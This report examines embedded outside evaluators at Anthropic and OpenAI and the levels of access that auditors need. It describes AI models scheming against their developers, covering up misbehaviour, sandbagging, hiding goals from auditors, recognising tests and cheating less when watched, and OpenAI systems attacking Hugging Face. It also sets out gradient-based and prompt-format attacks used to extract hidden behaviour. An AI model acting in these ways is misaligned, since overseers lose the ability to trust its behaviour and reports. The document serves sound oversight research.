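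An evaluator inside the company could test earlier checkpoints to see when the model began to recognise tests, or look through logs of ordinary work, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) describes four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely. The claims concern "subversion", a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it or its successors. The evidence for each claim is in a different part of the company.

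| Claim | Evidence an evaluator would need |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data, reward rules, checkpoints and records of changes during training |
| Strong tests find no tendency towards subversion | The company's test results and transcripts, and enough access to run further tests |
| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | Logs of internal use and of the behaviour that monitors flagged |
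| The company would detect subversive reasoning | Raw chains of thought and the monitoring systems themselves |

Someone with access only to the finished model can make some progress on the second claim but almost none on the first or third, however skilled they are, because a model's answers do not show what its trainers rewarded or what it did last month.

Records inside a company can also be unreliable. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems may start covering up evidence of their misbehaviour, and advised companies to treat the tools that record such evidence as security-critical. An embedded evaluator who relies on logs therefore has to check whether the systems could have altered them.

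### The pledges of September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised such access in September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal company systems.

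Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) summarises the relevant pledge as a promise to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This requires much less than Altman asked for. A company could meet it by giving an auditor a finished model for three days, which is not employee-like access.

The difference became important when OpenAI announced its programme in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He accepted that the programme may well satisfy the Accord but thought that OpenAI appeared to be retreating from Altman's stronger pledge.

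Developers and evaluators then began to publish their own conditions. In September, OpenAI set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one principle gives the company time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less so for a finding about poor management, which nobody could exploit.

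On 30 September 2026, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* that embedded evaluation programmes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Specific claims make it harder for a company to answer criticism with general statements about how seriously it takes safety. But an evaluator who only checks claims may miss a danger that nobody thought to make a claim about.

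### The agreements compared

Anthropic announced its first agreement, with the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff had begun working in its offices. It also named SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, as an evaluator. It said it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes general protocols for on-site work, disputes, conversations with staff, conflicts of interest and publication. The table compares the agreements whose terms are best known.

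| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator assesses | What it can use | Contact with employees | What it can publish | Length and resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR (six people) | Risks from Anthropic's models | Internal tools and systems, with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team | Works in Anthropic's offices | Its conclusions, without a company veto; Anthropic can require some redactions | Began in October 2026; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace |
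| Anthropic: Accenture | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Access comparable to an employee's | Can speak directly to employees | No reporting standard yet | Anthropic pays; each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research (six people) | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | Approved staff; others only after Apollo involves OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions | Four months; OpenAI supplies tools and computing power |
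| OpenAI: METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general protocol | OpenAI's general protocol | First of two planned assessments |
| OpenAI: Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Works on site; raises disputes with a designated contact first | Results on released models only; OpenAI can request redactions | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
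| OpenAI: Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal activity, through Goodfire's own software | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers | Findings as the work progresses | Continuing collaboration |

Anthropic's agreement with METR appears to be the broadest of those already under way. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that METR can publish its conclusions about the safety of Anthropic's models and that the company cannot veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For instance, METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research appeared with redactions.

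The agreement with Accenture is more ambitious, but it is still mostly a plan. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators would be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and talk to its staff. They could also report incidents and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic says that many details are still undecided.

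Each of OpenAI's agreements covers a narrower question, which may suit a short project. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining and repeat its searches and experiments as it learns more. This freedom is valuable because an evaluator who must list every test in advance cannot follow up on a surprising result. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which will test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

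Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make their models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's researchers may well discover things that nobody else could, but their assessment will mostly help the developer.

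**What evaluators may publish.** Both Apollo and Transluce must let OpenAI request redactions. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and will report which access requests OpenAI granted or declined.

Transluce has a further restriction that may matter more. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's staff will have access to at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about such models. Transluce will therefore publish specific results only about models that readers can already use. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

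The committee also handles disputes. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it must first go to its contact at the company, and can then go to executives and the committee. The committee's independence depends on its members. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, points out that nine of the 11 members of the Foundation's board also sit on the board of the for-profit business. One of the two exceptions is Zico Kolter, who chaired the committee when OpenAI restructured in 2025, so the overlap is less of a problem on the committee than on the board as a whole.

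Apollo can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

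A reasonable argument for such a rule is that an employee may be mistaken, and a rumour can do damage once an evaluator publishes it. But the rule also gives the company early notice of what its staff are saying, so employees may keep quiet, especially since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute that, by one researcher's account, concerned communication with METR.

### The dispute over "employee-like" access

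Many AI safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme was far from what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, where staff message one another. Von Arx argued that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

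Access to a company's Slack matters because evaluators can only request records they know exist. Formal documents usually describe what the company decided, while Slack messages show what people worried about beforehand and which warnings they set aside. Evaluators who never see these discussions may focus on the wrong system, even if their questions are good.

Transluce agreed with the critics about the label. When it announced its own pilot, it said its access was "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access, although it would see internal information that had generally not been available to outside evaluators.

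OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That may be true, but it does not address the criticism, which was about the difference between access to some sensitive tools and the access an employee has.

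Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had created it voluntarily and the partners were credible, but also thought it broke the promise made by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Both judgements can be right, because the programme gives outsiders more than they had a year earlier but less than Altman told the public to expect.

In its original announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research expected to study models throughout training, evaluations and internal deployment. By 4 December, it was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

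*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Apollo feared it might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Researchers at Nightingale agreed that the limits on access could prevent a definitive finding.

In the published terms, OpenAI divided Apollo's work into two stages and promised only "selected" models and checkpoints for the first, so a narrow start would not necessarily break the agreement. But Apollo also planned a second report on evaluations, internal deployment and the detection of subversive reasoning. One part of one model's training could not provide enough evidence for that report. If Meinke's description is right and OpenAI does not widen the access later, Apollo will be able to answer at most one of its four questions.

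The public learned about this within three weeks of the announcement. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, the public might have learned of the problem only from a vague final report, or never. The right doesn't give Apollo more data, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to get credit for access it hasn't provided.

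### Independence, money and expertise

An evaluator with full access may still not be independent. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture appears not to meet the second condition, at least for this work, because Anthropic pays it. The firm also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

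Anthropic recognised the problem and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). With pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund and someone else would hire the evaluators. An evaluator could then write a harsh report about a developer without risking its next contract with that developer. Until such a fund exists, an evaluator must take the company's money, find donors or work on a small scale.

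Transluce chose not to accept payment for its pilot, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs and providing equipment and workspace. The companies METR works with have likewise given it access to their models and tokens to use them for free. These contributions are much less troubling than fees, because an evaluator cannot pay its staff with them. But an evaluator can still depend on a company that gives it no money. METR cannot produce another Frontier Risk Report if the developers refuse to take part, and it has admitted that this affected its decisions about the first one.

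The company may also choose its evaluators. OpenAI reviews and approves each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible because the evaluators will see valuable secrets. But a company could abuse this power to exclude a persistent critic, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had. OpenAI's general protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could discourage evaluators from going easy on a future employer.

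Oversight also requires enough evaluators with the right skills. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. Anthropic also lists expertise among its requirements, including an understanding of how evaluations can go wrong when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Very few people outside the companies have this knowledge, and six of them cannot follow everything in a business with thousands of employees. Part of Anthropic and Accenture's planned investment could help if it trains evaluators who can later work for someone else.

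An evaluator that holds company secrets must be able to protect them. METR disclosed that it had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. That theft did not involve access to secret models, but an organisation with employee-like access to several developers would be a much more attractive target. OpenAI requires assessors to work on site and on OpenAI's devices, which is inconvenient for them but reasonable given this risk.

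### Authority to act on a finding

An evaluator may find a serious problem and still be unable to make the company fix it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release but could not check whether the final configuration of the model's safeguards worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that such tests have limited value if evaluators cannot verify that a model is safe to release and the company has no obligation to listen to them.

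Evaluators who work inside the companies under voluntary agreements also depend on the companies for access. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Anthropic has stressed that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, which is fair as a statement about blame but also leaves the decisions with the company. Evaluators can put pressure on a company mainly by publishing what they find, and this works only if customers, investors or officials react.

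Banking offers a useful comparison. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, has long stationed examiners at the largest American banks. The banks pay for this supervision through compulsory fees, but they cannot choose a more lenient examiner or withdraw partway through. The regulator can also order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. New York has borrowed part of this model for AI. The state agency that supervises banks will also enforce the RAISE Act and collect fees from large AI developers.

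Bank supervisors had legal authority over Silicon Valley Bank and extensive access to it, but were too slow to use them. When the bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings about its safety and soundness, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified problems but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Bank examiners also keep most of their findings confidential, so the public could not press them to act. METR and Apollo do better on this point because they publish their findings.

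In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues at AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes AI auditing, propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much an audit can prove. The lowest is close to the outside testing that leading companies already arrange, with limited time and access. Higher levels require more non-public information and less reliance on what the company says. At the highest level, auditors would check continuously and could detect deliberate deception by the company, which would make the results reliable enough to support an international treaty.

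For the Frontier Risk Report, METR went beyond the usual tests of a single model and examined how companies used and monitored AI. But the report fell far short of the highest level of assurance, since a company that wanted to deceive METR could have withheld records or dropped out. Anthropic's agreement with METR could get closer, if six people with broad access can check the company's answers against its own systems. Transluce's six weeks with selected material will probably support only limited conclusions, although Transluce may judge the particular tests it examines very well. The word "embedded" obscures these differences, and a published assurance level would help readers see them.

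The evaluators claim less than some of their critics suggest. METR's staff have warned for years against assuming that METR officially oversees all the leading companies and would raise the alarm if something went wrong. They have also argued that the companies' willingness to share information limits outside evaluation more than METR's capacity or expertise does. Apollo Research calls its principles a minimal starting point, and Transluce accepts that embedded assessments cannot replace public transparency and other forms of oversight.

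They argue that taking part is still worthwhile because each agreement can improve on the last. METR obtained the right to publish an industry-wide report without the companies' approval, and Apollo obtained the right to describe its restrictions. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment based on broader and deeper access, but they have not yet settled the terms.

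## Inspecting a model at different levels of access

The organisations that began assessing OpenAI's models in November 2026 receive different materials. Goodfire, for example, works with the models' internal activity, while Transluce gets mostly transcripts, tests and documents. The materials inspectors receive determine which tests they can run, and so which questions they can answer.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an inspector can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access adds the rest, including the weights. The paper uses the term "outside-the-box" for access to material beyond the model itself, such as documentation, code and the results of the company's own tests.

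Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a model has a hidden goal. For example, it might favour one country's interests when users discuss foreign policy, but deny this when they ask. The table uses this example to compare the kinds of access.

| Access | What the inspector receives | Tests that become possible | Possible evidence of the hidden goal | What the inspector still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
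| Black-box | The model's answers to any input | Fixed sets of questions; attacks written by hand or found by trial and error | Slanted answers | Whether the slant appears on subjects nobody tried |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Finer measurements; attacks guided by the probabilities | A slanted answer that the model nearly gave | What inside the model produces the slant |
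| White-box | Weights, internal activity and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune | Attacks guided by gradients; study of the model's internal workings; fine-tuning | Internal signals that change the model's answers about that country | How the goal arose, and whether the developer knew |
| Documentation, code and staff | Training methods and data, source code, internal test results, help from engineers | Review of the methods, the data and the developer's decisions | Training examples or reward rules that encouraged the slant | Whether the finished model has the goal |

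The documents in the last row are a different kind of access, not a higher level. They can show who put a slant into a model, which an inspector might not learn from the weights, but they don't let the inspector test the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want audit reports to state what access the auditors had. A finding of no hidden goal is weak evidence if the auditors could only ask the model questions.

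### What questions can and cannot show

Black-box tests work well when a problem is common. If the model is biased in most conversations, the inspector can expose the bias by writing several hundred questions about international disputes, swapping the names of the countries and counting how often the model's judgement changes.

A rare trigger is much harder to find. The model might show its bias only to users who say they work for a foreign ministry, and the inspector may never think to try that. An inspector needs only one bad answer to prove that a problem exists, but cannot rule one out from good answers without further assumptions, because there are far too many possible inputs to try them all.

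Asking the model to explain its decisions does not solve this, because language models' explanations tend not to match the reasoning that produced those decisions, as Casper and colleagues point out. They also warn that a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

Grey-box access makes some of these measurements more precise. Before a language model writes each word or part of a word, it assigns a probability to every option. If asked which of two countries started a dispute, it might give one name a probability of 55% and the other 45%. An inspector with black-box access would have to ask many times to estimate this split, but one with grey-box access can see the probabilities after asking once. If the split moves to 80–20 when the user mentions a ministry, the inspector has found a clue they would probably have missed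 by reading a single answer.

### How gradients and internal activity help

An inspector looking for the trigger by trial and error learns only whether each attempt worked. An inspector with access to gradients also learns what to try next. A gradient is a list of numbers that show how much a slight change to each part of the input would raise or lower a chosen output.

An attacker can use the gradient directly on an image by making every pixel a little lighter or darker. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so attack programs for text use the gradient to shortlist promising word changes, try them, keep the best and repeat. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them.

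People without white-box access to a model can still get some of the benefits by using an open-weight one. Casper and colleagues report that researchers produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running a gradient-based search on an open-weight model and then sending the resulting text to the closed models. This relies on the models sharing a weakness, so it is less likely to reveal a goal that only one model has.

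An inspector can also study a model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of its network produces as it processes text. The inspector can collect pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as an honest and a dishonest reply to the same question, and record the activations for both. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction that roughly represents honesty inside the model.

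The inspector can then build a "probe", which measures how strongly that direction appears when the model handles new text. But a probe can only show that the model has some information. Any model that knows about foreign policy will have activations related to particular countries, and most such models have no secret loyalty. To test whether the direction affects the model's behaviour, the inspector can add it to the activations or remove it while the model is writing, which researchers call steering, and see whether the model's judgements about a dispute change.

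White-box tests can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor worried that a model panders to users' politics could train a classifier to predict from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model probably can't tailor its answers to the user's politics. A single failed classifier would be much weaker evidence, since the classifier itself might be bad.

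Fine-tuning, another white-box method, can bring out abilities that the model normally conceals.

### What documents, code and staff add

Even a skilled inspector may need weeks to work out how to run a large model properly. The developer's code and settings can save most of that time. If the developer also shares its internal test results, the inspector can see what it has already checked and look elsewhere.

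For the hidden goal, the most useful records would explain why the model changed. Suppose an early version treated both countries evenly and a later one did not. The inspector could ask which data and reward rules the developer introduced in between, and whether anyone noticed the change. With only the finished model, the inspector might find the slant but mistake an accident for sabotage, or the reverse.

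*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as a separate part of access. Inspectors with only days mostly use the tests they brought, while those with weeks can design tests for the particular model, notice when a test is faulty and run it again.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Charnock and colleagues treat a model's chain of thought as an optional addition to black-box access because it is text rather than internal activity. A company may still withhold it or show customers an edited version, so outsiders who want the raw text usually have to ask for it.

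A model's raw reasoning can distinguish cases that look the same in its answers. If a model fails a chemistry test, its reasoning may reveal whether it lacked the knowledge or knew the answer and chose to fail. *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy brief from the research institute IAPS, notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) comes from reading such reasoning. Apollo Research also treats this reasoning as one indication that a model's deception is deliberate.

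A model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic looked for signs that its Mythos Preview model suspected it was being tested. The model mentioned this suspicion at a rate of 0.8%, while tools that read its activations found unstated suspicion at a rate of 6.5%. The second figure is an estimate because the tools can make mistakes, but an inspector with only the written reasoning would have missed most of this suspicion.

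Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. If developers penalise the bad thoughts they see, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Developers may also move to designs that do not reason in readable text, and IAPS warns that competition could push them to do so. Inspectors should therefore follow up suspicious passages, but not take clean reasoning as proof that nothing is wrong.

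### The hidden-objectives experiment

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find a model's hidden goal. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the developers intended. They did this partly using documents that described the behaviour, and then trained the model to resist attempts to make it reveal its objective. Four teams of human auditors investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment as one of the starting points for *AuditBench*.

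The experiment also introduced a way to get around the model's training. Developers train a chat model to be careful about what it writes as the assistant, but the model can also predict what a user would write. The auditor formats the input so that the model writes the user's next message, which may contain information that the assistant's reply would leave out. Another technique removes the chat format and has the model continue a piece of plain text.

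The result shows that skilled people can find a concealed goal in at least one model. But they knew there was something to find, which a real inspector would not. Four teams are also too few to measure how much each kind of access helps. Limited access could explain the one failure, but so could the team's skills, its choice of methods or bad luck. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, it would be the team with the least access a quarter of the time.

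The same people also cannot repeat the experiment, because they now know the answer. Later researchers have dealt with this by using more models and replacing the human auditors with AI agents.

### Later tests of auditing methods

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that hide their ability. One team fine-tuned five models and made some of them underperform in certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Black-box methods failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model well. Probes were more promising, but other behaviours that the first team had trained into the models could make them give wrong results. Further training on one correct example consistently restored the models' full performance.

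AuditBench, the benchmark from Sheshadri and colleagues, allows a much larger comparison. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The team planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

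The agent could chat with the model in every set-up, and in most it also had one extra tool. It investigated every model 16 times with each set-up. The table gives some of the results.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Kind of tool | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Many plain-text openings for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's message | Black-box | 53.2% |
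| Many first words of an answer for the model to complete | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Nothing | – | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The agent often didn't use the techniques, or used them badly. For instance, it never tried plain-text continuation in about two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

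White-box tools had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. One of these models was biased against AI regulation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable topics. The tool picked up topics related to regulation, and the agent then asked about them. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with a tool that describes activations in words, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

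Steering the models towards honesty made the agent perform worse because the models reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent time on these false leads. An inspector who trusted this tool could wrongly accuse a developer of planting a goal in a model.

These results count against the assumption that deeper access automatically gives better answers. But they reflect the agent's skill as well as the tools it used. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model since surpassed by much stronger ones, and a human expert might have made better use of the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their models have narrow, deliberately planted behaviours, which may be easier to find than a goal that develops gradually during ordinary training.

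How a model was trained affected the success rate about as much as which tool was used. The average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with a real hidden goal.

Calling the best-performing tools "black-box" is slightly misleading. They don't need access to weights or activations, but they do need control over the input format, which a company can deny to ordinary customers. Some of the most useful access may therefore be fairly easy for a developer to provide.

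### When a model recognises the test

Apollo Research's test of Astra was inconclusive partly because the model often suspected it was being tested. The ability to recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness, can undermine all of the methods above, because a model with a hidden slant might suppress it during an inspection and show it to ordinary users afterwards.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured whether 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers gave the models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation served a practical purpose or was meant to assess the model. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89,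 and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than its predecessors.

Part of this ability may come from spotting differences in style. Every model Li and colleagues checked rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. A benchmark that mixes these sources can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is. The researchers also asked the models directly, so the scores measure what models can do when prompted. A model may consider the question much less often unprompted, and it could also lie when asked.

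In at least some tests, models' answers seldom mention that they are being tested unless they are prompted to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 3,000 answers from each of six open-weight models on an honesty test. For every model, at least 93.9% of the answers contained no sign that the model had recognised the test.

Anthropic has reported much higher rates for its own recent models, using tools that read their activations. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a significant choice. The rates for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic did not say how the model's behaviour changed. Readers therefore know that the audit results may be distorted,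 but not by how much or in which direction.

Researchers can edit a model's written reasoning to measure how speculation about being tested affects its behaviour. Apollo Research did this with OpenAI's o3 model in a joint project with OpenAI. Removing passages in which o3 speculated about being tested raised the share of runs with covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, adding such passages lowered the share from 24.5% to 18.6%. An inspector who can only send questions and read answers cannot run this experiment.

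A simpler way to check whether a model behaves differently when it is told it is being tested is to add a sentence to the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could solve by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it covers one task. The sentence may also have worked partly as a hint to behave well. Still, an inspector who ran only the labelled version would have underestimated the newer model's cheating by a factor of almost five.

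Developers may be able to counter evaluation awareness by suppressing the internal signals linked to it. Anthropic did this in two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found that some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research argues that a company that uses this method in its own tests should let outside evaluators use it too. The company could do so without handing over the weights, by offering a version of the model with an adjustable setting.

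### Problems that the final checkpoint hides

Most outside tests have taken place after training, just before release. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) recommended auditing models at about this stage, after initial training and before anyone adapts them for particular uses, with separate audits of the company and of the finished applications. Testing a model at this stage makes sense if its faults are visible, because the final version is the one people will use.

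Inspection works less well for a model that has learned to hide its faults. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) starts from two conditions that such a model must meet to escape detection. It must never misbehave when someone might notice, and its reasoning must be too hard to read for inspectors to work out what it would do at other times. A model may develop these skills gradually, so an earlier checkpoint could have the same goal but be much worse at hiding it.

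The share of tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly identified as tests rose from 20% to 80% during training, according to Anthropic figures reported by Li and colleagues. Someone who tested only the last checkpoint would have seen a model that usually identified tests. Earlier checkpoints could have shown how it behaved when it did so less often.

The developer's repairs can also remove evidence. Suppose engineers notice that a model's reasoning keeps mentioning how to please its grader. They could fix the grader, or train the model on examples of more acceptable reasoning. Either repair might produce a final checkpoint whose reasoning no longer mentions pleasing the grader, but after the second, the model may still tend to do what pleases the grader. Apollo Research therefore proposes that developers log each problem they saw in training and what they did about it, and show this log to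 outside reviewers.

It also proposes testing intermediate checkpoints and inspecting the training data. A developer could begin by running an outside evaluator's tests on its own checkpoints and returning the results. Direct access to the checkpoints would be better, because the evaluator could then follow up on anything odd. This work can be done during training, so it need not delay a release. Researchers can already do it for fully open models such as SwaFlow, whose developers published hundreds of checkpoints.

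Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether hidden goals are easier to detect during training. No one has yet caught a model with a stable, well-hidden goal of its own outside an experiment, so nobody can check whether inspecting earlier checkpoints would reveal one. If a model concealed its goal from the beginning, those checkpoints would not help.

Developers use models internally before release, which is a more practical reason to inspect them earlier and does not depend on this theory. Apollo Research says that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose in development long before the final checkpoint. No test just before release could have prevented the attack.

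### When simple tests are enough

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious than *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. With this access, an auditor can question a model thousands of times at low cost, and another auditor can repeat the work. The same questions work on models with completely different designs. Black-box access also carries fewer risks than deeper access.

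Outsiders with deep access could leak the developer's valuable information or learn how to get past a model's safeguards, and even the probabilities of the next word can reveal some details of the model's design. Setting up secure access also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems with measures that other industries already use.

A sceptic can add that the benefits of white-box access are uncertain. In AuditBench, the best black-box tools beat every white-box tool, and one white-box tool did serious harm. Even supporters of white-box audits accept that researchers cannot yet fully explain how a large model works. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, describes combining white-box methods with black-box tests and data analysis as a largely unsolved problem. A company could reasonably object to exposing its most valuable secrets to methods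 that may not work.

Outsiders can answer many questions about a model without access to its weights. If a city wants to know whether a chatbot gives worse advice to people who write in Turkish, it should ask the chatbot many questions in Turkish and compare the answers with those it gives in other languages. The answers show directly what residents would experience.

The argument is weaker for hidden goals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* holds that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice. That is true only if the model behaves the same way in tests and in use, and the results for o3 and Fable 5.2 suggest that some models do not. The black-box methods in the sandbagging experiment failed similarly, because the models were good at appearing weak. Besides using the immature tools, an inspector with white-box access can fine-tune the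 model, which worked in that experiment, and suppress its awareness of the test.

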